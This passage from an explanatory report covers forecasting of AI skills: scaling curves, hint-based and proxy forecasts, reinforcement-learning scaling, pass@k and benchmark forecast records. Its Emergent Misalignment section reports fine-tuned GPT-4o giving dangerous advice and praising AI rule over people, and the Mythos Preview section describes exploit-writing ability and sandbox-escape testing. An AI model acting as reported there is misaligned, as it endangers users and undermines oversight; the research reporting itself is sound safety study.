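Leaving out the models near chance, as Krajewski and colleagues did, would leave nothing to fit. Researchers can give each model thousands of attempts at every problem until it succeeds, but the compute required grows quickly. They can also use data from other models. Marin forecast both the loss and the accuracy of the largest Delphi model. Because every model in the ladder was at chance, it took the relation between loss and accuracy from models outside Delphi. This works only if the relation is the same in both sets of models.

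### Hints that make a test easier

The Stanford researchers make the test easier by giving models hints. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, without the final answer. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. The hint level, H, sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. With enough help, even weak models get some problems right, and larger models still tend to do better than smaller ones.

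The researchers then fit one curve to every combination of model and hint level:

accuracy = max(F, low + (high − low) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it goes up by 1 for every tenfold increase. The values "low" and "high" are the bottom and top of the S-shaped curve, and F is a floor that lets accuracy stay flat before the rise begins. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ measure how much compute and hints help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve.

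For a made-up example, set F and "low" to 0, "high" to 1, and the expression inside σ to 1.5(C − 23) + 6H − 1. The accuracies of three small models would then be:

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Three quarters | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.1% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.4% | 7.6% | 27% | 62% |

The column without hints is almost useless for a forecast, but the other columns show that giving a model another quarter of the solution raises its score as much as training it with ten times the compute. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP has a thousand times the compute of the one in the last row. Without hints, it should therefore score about 27 percent, as the smaller model does with three quarters of the solution.

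The researchers tested this on Delphi by forecasting the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the smaller models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP to the standard fit reduced its error only to 12 points.

This forecast used a third kind of hint, because weak models could make little use of written solutions. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12 percent even when shown the whole solution except its final answer. The researchers therefore let a stronger teacher model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama with the solution in its prompt, influence the choice of each token. A higher H gives the teacher more influence. At moderate to high hint levels, the teacher alone was more accurate than the two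 models combined, so results at those levels partly reflect the teacher's ability.

The method also needs several training runs per size. Over nine forecasts from different parts of the ladder, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over the available random seeds, usually three per size, and 10.2 points when they used only the original seed. Some of the skill differences between sizes in a single-seed ladder are evidently due to chance, as they were in the small networks that learned addition.

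Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For the post-trained models, the researchers averaged the forecasts from the two kinds of written hint. On Delphi, each of these forecasts was far off by itself when the target used more than ten times the compute of the fitted models. The average did well because one forecast was too low and the other too high, but a forecaster cannot count on errors cancelling.

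The results are promising, but all the large models already existed when the researchers made their forecasts. The researchers had also looked at results from complete model families before choosing the equation, so the test was easier than a forecast registered in advance. Of the five families, only Delphi was built as a scaling ladder with one data recipe. Every problem also needs a verified solution with readable reasoning, which will be harder to get as developers move to problems that few people can solve.

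Dangerous skills can also be expensive to test. The researchers estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack used by the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. They suggest replaying part of a successful attack as a hint and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this.

### Fine-tuning, proxy scores and early checkpoints

Charlie Snell and colleagues had used a related idea in 2024. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of data from the task instead of giving them hints. The more data a model is fine-tuned on, the smaller it can be and still show the skill. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the point where a model has seen almost no task data. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether a skill would appear in models with up to four times the compute, a much smaller increase than in the Delphi forecast.

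Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts an expert's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run the model over a worked solution and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the steps. The team calculated 80 such scores and used the early part of a training run to choose one for each test.

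One experiment tested this method on a single run of OLMo-3-7B, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to forecast ten test scores at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the loss on general text and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute. On one test, OpenBookQA, the forecast from the chosen score missed by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exact. Because every checkpoint came from the same run, the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict a large model from small ones.

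The evidence is stronger for using the same scores to choose between options. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to compare 25 training datasets, and correctly picked the better dataset in more than 85 percent of pairs. This took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger model they used to check the results. A developer who only wants to know which dataset is better doesn't need to predict the score either one will produce.

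Forecasters can also learn the shape of the curve from other models' training histories. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 runs, each with results on 66 tasks. The network predicts later scores in a new run from the first 20 percent of that run. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The network also produced ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results, and they contained 77.6 percent.

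When Hu and colleagues moved to model families with different data and architectures, the errors of the S-shaped curves rose about fourfold. The network's errors rose less. The network can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, because the developer has to train for a while before using it. But it could give some warning of a skill before the run is finished, if a test for that skill exists and the developer uses the test throughout training.

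### Fits across many developers' models

Most developers don't publish model ladders, so some researchers pool models from many sources. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues fitted a few underlying capability factors to the benchmark scores of public models and used them to predict performance on other tasks. They allowed each model family to turn compute into capability at its own rate, so a forecaster can fit families with different training recipes together. The forecast still depends on new models resembling the old ones.

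In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the scores developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted a curve to results from thousands of post-trained models on six tests, such that 98 percent of the models should fall below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reaches 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on the hardest problems in the maths benchmark MATH.

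To test whether the curves hold over time, the team fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four tests of knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. The team estimated that the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent.

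The maths result shows how a forecast based on compute alone can fail. Someone who had fitted an early curve and waited for larger models would have missed a huge improvement in small ones. The team checked each curve only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the stable results are evidence that a curve stays valid over time, but not that it extends to larger models. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points in the share of models below it, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

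Zhang and colleagues also found that three common factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the six scores, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Compute therefore predicts a model's general level better than it predicts whether the model will be unusually strong at, say, maths.

### When to trust a forecast of a skill

A developer can check several conditions before relying on a skill forecast.

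1. The small models should share the planned model's architecture, data mixture and training recipe, and take the test in the same format. If the developer intends to change the post-training, the small models need the same change.
2. Some of the small models should score clearly above chance. If none does, the forecaster needs a substitute, such as hints, that has already predicted a similar skill in the same family.
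3. There should be several runs at each size. Large changes in a small model's score between neighbouring checkpoints are a cheap warning sign. Bhagia and colleagues found that tasks with noisier task losses had larger forecast errors.
4. The method should have passed a rehearsal over the same distance. Before using models of up to 10^20 FLOP to predict one at 10^23, a developer can use models of up to 10^18 FLOP to predict one at 10^21. A method that fails the rehearsal is unlikely to do better on the real forecast.
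5. The forecaster should publish the method, the scoring rule and a range of likely scores before the large model's results are known.

If a test is familiar and small models already do well on it, a forecast that meets these conditions should come within a few points of the actual score over a tenfold increase in compute. The best evidence on whether a skill absent from every small model can be forecast is still the GSM8K forecast on Delphi, which covers one ladder of models and one kind of maths.

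## Abilities added or revealed after pretraining

Most skill forecasts describe a model at the end of pretraining, but people use models after post-training and with tools, which can make them far more capable. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent (a model that works in many steps and can run software) has to fix real faults in programs. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that pretrained models score close to zero on it, even with many attempts, because they can't reliably operate the tools. When the team fine-tuned three such models on 16.8 billion tokens, the models scored 29, 53 and 61 percent. The developers' finished versions scored 7 to 10 points higher. Even a perfect forecast of the pretrained models' scores would have missed nearly all of this ability.

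### Where the gains come from

Reinforcement learning is one source of these abilities, and developers are using more compute for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

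More computation per answer also helps, through longer written reasoning or repeated attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

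Tools and surrounding software can matter as much, as GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly fivefold gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness showed.

Finally, a tester may get better at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can already do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the same model could achieve under good conditions. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require knowing the best possible way to use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions a software bug that limited some tests to 200,000 tokens of context for models that could use a million. It also reports that in outside cybersecurity tests the model's performance was still rising at the token limit, so those results are a lower bound on what it can do.

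### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common scale for such gains. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

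| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, software that runs a model as an agent | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
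| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Under the direct accuracy law of Krajewski and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.2, a model that scores 55 percent on a four-option test would score about 70 percent with 20 times the compute. A technique that improves performance as much as 20 times the compute would therefore make a forecast of 55 percent about 15 points too low, even if the forecast was exactly right for the pretrained model.

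These figures are dated, and they were rough to begin with. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one kind of task often doesn't carry over to others, as the InstructGPT row shows. Forecasters also can't multiply the factors together, because nobody had measured how much the techniques overlap or how the gains change with larger models.

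### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

For reinforcement learning on maths problems, the number to extrapolate is a pass rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, so Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In a made-up case with R₀ = 20 percent, A = 60 percent, C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the pass rate is 40 percent after 4,000 GPU-hours, 47 percent after 8,000, 52 percent after 16,000 and 58 percent after 100,000.

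Researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on maths problems, holding out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each held-out problem 16 times. The researchers fitted a curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. They repeated the test on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000. Three runs of one recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about two percentage points.

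Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on details of the recipe. With their baseline recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer written answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A developer who compared recipes only on short runs could therefore choose one that would do worse in longer runs.

This is good evidence that a stable run will continue along its curve. It is much weaker evidence about the finished system, for two reasons. First, the forecasts concern held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stalled while the pass rate on these held-out problems kept improving. Second, fitting each curve requires early results from the model it describes. Scout did better than the smaller model while using a sixth as much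 reinforcement-learning compute, but Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that predicts the ceiling from a model's size and pretraining.

The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most runs end well before they reach a plateau, so several groups use a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute instead of an S-curve. Both fit the observed part of a run almost perfectly. In the made-up case, a straight line through the results at 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours gives 53 percent at 16,000 GPU-hours, one point above the S-curve. At 100,000 GPU-hours it gives 71 percent, 12 points too high. The study found that extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable for maths and average scores, but less so for coding and planning.

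### Progress within one long task

An agent can also improve during a task without changing its weights, by trying things and reading the feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team, measured this improvement on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal proof and games. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. The average of each model's best scores so far closely followed a curve like Khatri's, with elapsed time in place of compute and a starting value of zero.

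The team proposes that each solved part of a task helps with the parts that remain. If x is the solved share and every solved part helps every unsolved one equally, the gain in x for each proportional increase in time is proportional to x(1 − x). Solving this equation gives the S-curve, with progress slow at first, fastest when half the task is solved, and slow again near the end.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores over the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below one point. But the forecast extended to less than twice the observed time, and each score was the best so far, which can never fall, so the curves were smoother than the agents' actual progress. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. The error of the fit shrank steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks, so EdgeBench supports forecasts of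 an average score over many tasks but gives little help in predicting whether an agent will finish a particular task by a given time.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

Reinforcement learning could create skills in a pretrained model, or make the model more often use skills it already had. Which of these it does partly determines whether anyone can forecast the result from the pretrained model. Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

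Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one in 10 percent of attempts and the other in 2 percent. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 6 to 45 percent, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 percent. Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

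Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across several benchmarks, model families and training algorithms. They concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained models. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result from *The Invisible Leash* (2025), in which models that improved at pass@1 lost access to more correct solutions than they gained.

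The two main replies are that the training was too short and that it lacked outside help. On the first, Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours. Its developers claim that the model found strategies beyond its original abilities. On the second, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The guidance brings in information that the original model may not have had, so this result doesn't contradict the claim about training on right-or-wrong rewards alone, but it does show that developers can get past the limit.

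Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. On a test where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts, on average, has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256. If training then raises its success rate to 90 percent, researchers could disagree about whether the skill is new or was latent, though the distinction would hardly matter to most users. Self-play in Go shows that reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond its starting abilities when the game supplies endless new problems. For language models, the evidence so far suggests that ordinary training on checkable problems mostly makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and that longer or better-guided training can add new abilities.

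### Ranking models before their post-training

If post-training mostly builds on what is already there, a developer should be able to look for it in the pretrained model. Ordinary pass@k fails for coding agents, because a model that can't operate the tools scores zero at any affordable k. Yu and colleagues worked around this with recordings of successful attempts by stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5:

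1. They replayed each recording and ran the task's tests after every change to the code.
2. They found the decisive step, at which the tests first passed.
3. They gave a pretrained model everything before that step and examined how it handled the step itself.

The three measures were how much probability the model gave to the recorded action, whether it could tell that action apart from three that had failed, and whether any of several continuations it generated passed the tests.

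The team ranked ten pretrained models by these measures and compared the results with a ranking by the finished versions' existing scores on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. With 16 continuations per task, the correlation was 0.988, meaning that only two adjacent models had swapped places. When the recordings came from a different benchmark, the three measures gave correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Ranking the models by their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, gave a correlation of −0.39, so choosing a model by that score would have been worse than choosing at random.

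This result also complicates the dispute over whether post-training creates new skills. Given the earlier work on each task, the pretrained Qwen model passed the tests at the decisive step on 47 percent of tasks within 32 attempts. It evidently had much of the ability to write the crucial change before fine-tuning, but lacked the ability to reach that point unaided. By ordinary pass@k, however, fixing a fault in a large program looks like a skill that post-training created.

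Developers could use the method to decide which model to put through an expensive round of post-training. It predicts how models will rank but not their scores, and the post-trained models already existed when the team tested it. It also needs a stronger agent that has already solved the task, so a leading developer can't use it to foresee a skill that no system has yet shown.

### Mythos Preview and the unplanned exploits

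In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. An exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, is much harder to produce than a report of the flaw. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous best model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
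|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Less severe crashes found in about 1,000 open projects | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers in the same projects | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the exploits to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. The system card is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it, because its description of training is too general to show whether the tasks included security exercises. It describes training on web pages, other datasets and text generated by models, followed by post-training to make the model an assistant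 with the values Anthropic wants.

When Anthropic developed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, it had a small research team improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws. It deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Mythos Preview benefited from similar work, its exploits were a by-product of defensive training as well as of general progress. Anthropic's claim that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to exploit flaws is plausible, but nobody outside the company can inspect the training data to check it.

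The size of the jump is partly due to the test. An exploit needs many correct steps in a row, so steady improvement in coding could look like a new ability. The same can happen when arithmetic is graded all-or-nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Anthropic's formal version of the Firefox test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one.

Anthropic saw early in training that the model would probably be very strong in general, and it reports that tests revealed the leap in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently judged the model a step up from earlier ones, in a field that was already improving fast. Forecasters therefore had reason to expect better attacks eventually, but they had no way to tell from Opus 4.6's two successes that the next model would produce exploits routinely. The model still failed in a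 simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain it.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as dangerous advice or praise for the idea of AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

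The change did not occur when the user in the training examples asked for the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the answers.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They had failed to predict GPT-4o's behaviour rather than its skill, since it could already write such answers if asked for them in a story. Fine-tuning changed what it did by default, which no test of its abilities would have revealed.

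In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. None of the strong runs stayed better aligned outside the task while fitting the training data equally well. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could use this signal to decide which questions to test first, but would still need a reason to suspect that fine-tuning on bad code might change the model's answers about anything else.

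## Forecasts and measurement beyond human level

Developers who forecast a skill usually extrapolate from smaller models that they trained themselves. Outside forecasters have the harder task of predicting the best score that anyone's model will reach on a named test by a given date. They have to guess how the skill will grow, and also what researchers will invent, how much companies will spend and when they will publish. Enough of those dates have passed to score the forecasts, and some were too high and others too low.

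### Forecasts that were too slow

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised the 2021 contest that Bowman described. One of its tests was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent, a score they had given almost no probability. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57 percent and the result was 68 percent. On another test, which measures whether image networks can handle deliberately altered pictures, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

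On the day the question closed, Google published the model that scored 50.3 percent. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have been too high. Predicting the best score by a certain date therefore partly requires predicting when companies will publish.

Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 as probability distributions, and the June 2023 results for both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of them. He also listed the improvements he expected, and most of them happened, though he forgot that larger models would train on more text.

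Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in AI or another field and the rest "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and domain experts 8.6 percent. Across the Olympiad and three language tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and domain experts 24.6 percent. But participants greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper and carbon capture would grow. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly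 because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

Experts were still underestimating AI progress at the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent.

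That result is less dramatic than it looks, because 33 percent was only five problems out of 15. A reader of the post pointed out that the previous four best models had each solved only one problem, but three different ones between them. A model that solves 20 percent of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six. The forecast was for the best score, which one lucky result can raise even if other results are unlucky. The experts were probably too cautious, but by less than the four-year gap suggests.

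### Forecasts that were too fast

In a survey that Epoch AI analysed with two other groups, 421 people predicted several results for the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
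| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real programs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the error. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept scores near 80 percent. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84 percent.

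*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that fully automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. It predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. Lifland's own forecast was slower.

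*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and AI's speed-up of AI research were behind the predictions, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew at 66 percent of the pace on the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 104 percent of the pace on the trajectory the project had meant to draw.

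The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged over categories because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average over predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Later in 2026 the team estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's and used 75 percent as a working figure. It had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, so the rise from 65 percent doesn't show that progress sped up. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places two years away takes two years and eight months.

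Some individual predictions were further off. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also lists a forecaster who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, although OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution from a later model nine months after the deadline.

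We can't tell whose long-term forecasts to believe from their short-term records. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Long-term forecasts still differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over coding within years.

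### A steady average with surprising parts

Forecasts of a broad average have held up better since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on dozens of tests into one number for each model. It assumes that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these values together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 has an index of about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) has 167. Since 2024 the highest index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year.

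In January 2026, when the best model scored 154, one forecaster predicted that the top score would be 169 at the end of the year, assuming growth continued at the recent rate. Astra scored within two points of this in September. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), the same forecaster wrote that a prediction about a single measure, the length of software tasks that models could complete, was clearly too conservative by early March.

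Scores on a single test can change quickly while the index rises steadily. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check, the best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 percent 14 months later. Between those results, Epoch AI corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Errors affected 42 percent of problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. If the same share of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a model that scored 5 percent would have scored about 9 percent on a clean set, so the correction explains little of the rise.

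The index formula can produce a rise like this without any change in the speed of progress. Take a made-up test with a difficulty of 158 and a steepness of 0.4:

| Capability | Months at 15 points a year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 4% |
| 154 | 3 | 17% |
| 158 | 6 | 50% |
| 162 | 10 | 83% |
| 166 | 13 | 96% |

A forecaster who saw only the first row could not have predicted the last row, because many different curves fit a handful of correct answers. The same problem arises with small models that score near zero.

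Models also have different strengths. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for individual subjects, and its *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have usually been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general index implies. On the made-up test, a model with a general index of 158 should score 50 percent, but if its index for the test's subject is five points higher, it should score 88 percent.

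Such deviations mostly cancel in an average. If the scores on 37 tests each differed from the forecast by about 10 percentage points, independently, their average would typically be off by only 1.6 points. They don't cancel when something changes all the scores together. Epoch AI found that the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. By September 2026, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been about 17 points too low, more than a year of progress at the new rate.

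The trend may have changed again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so outsiders can't yet check it.

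Cybersecurity skills have also been harder to forecast than average capability. The 2025 survey's forecast for Cybench was too low, and in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the newest models were ahead of the trend it had drawn from earlier ones. A government that planned its defences around the general index would have expected these skills later than they arrived.

### Measuring ability in human hours

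METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling of 100 percent by asking how long a task a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement takes these steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has to use an expert's estimate.
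2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

A simple version of the curve is p = h / (h + t), where t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. On this curve, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually works several times as fast as a person. The horizon describes what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, because the contractors, like the agents, don't know the project beforehand.

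Recent estimates suggest that the time horizon doubles about every four months, but each doubling doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this flat stretch could exaggerate their progress before then, but not their progress since.

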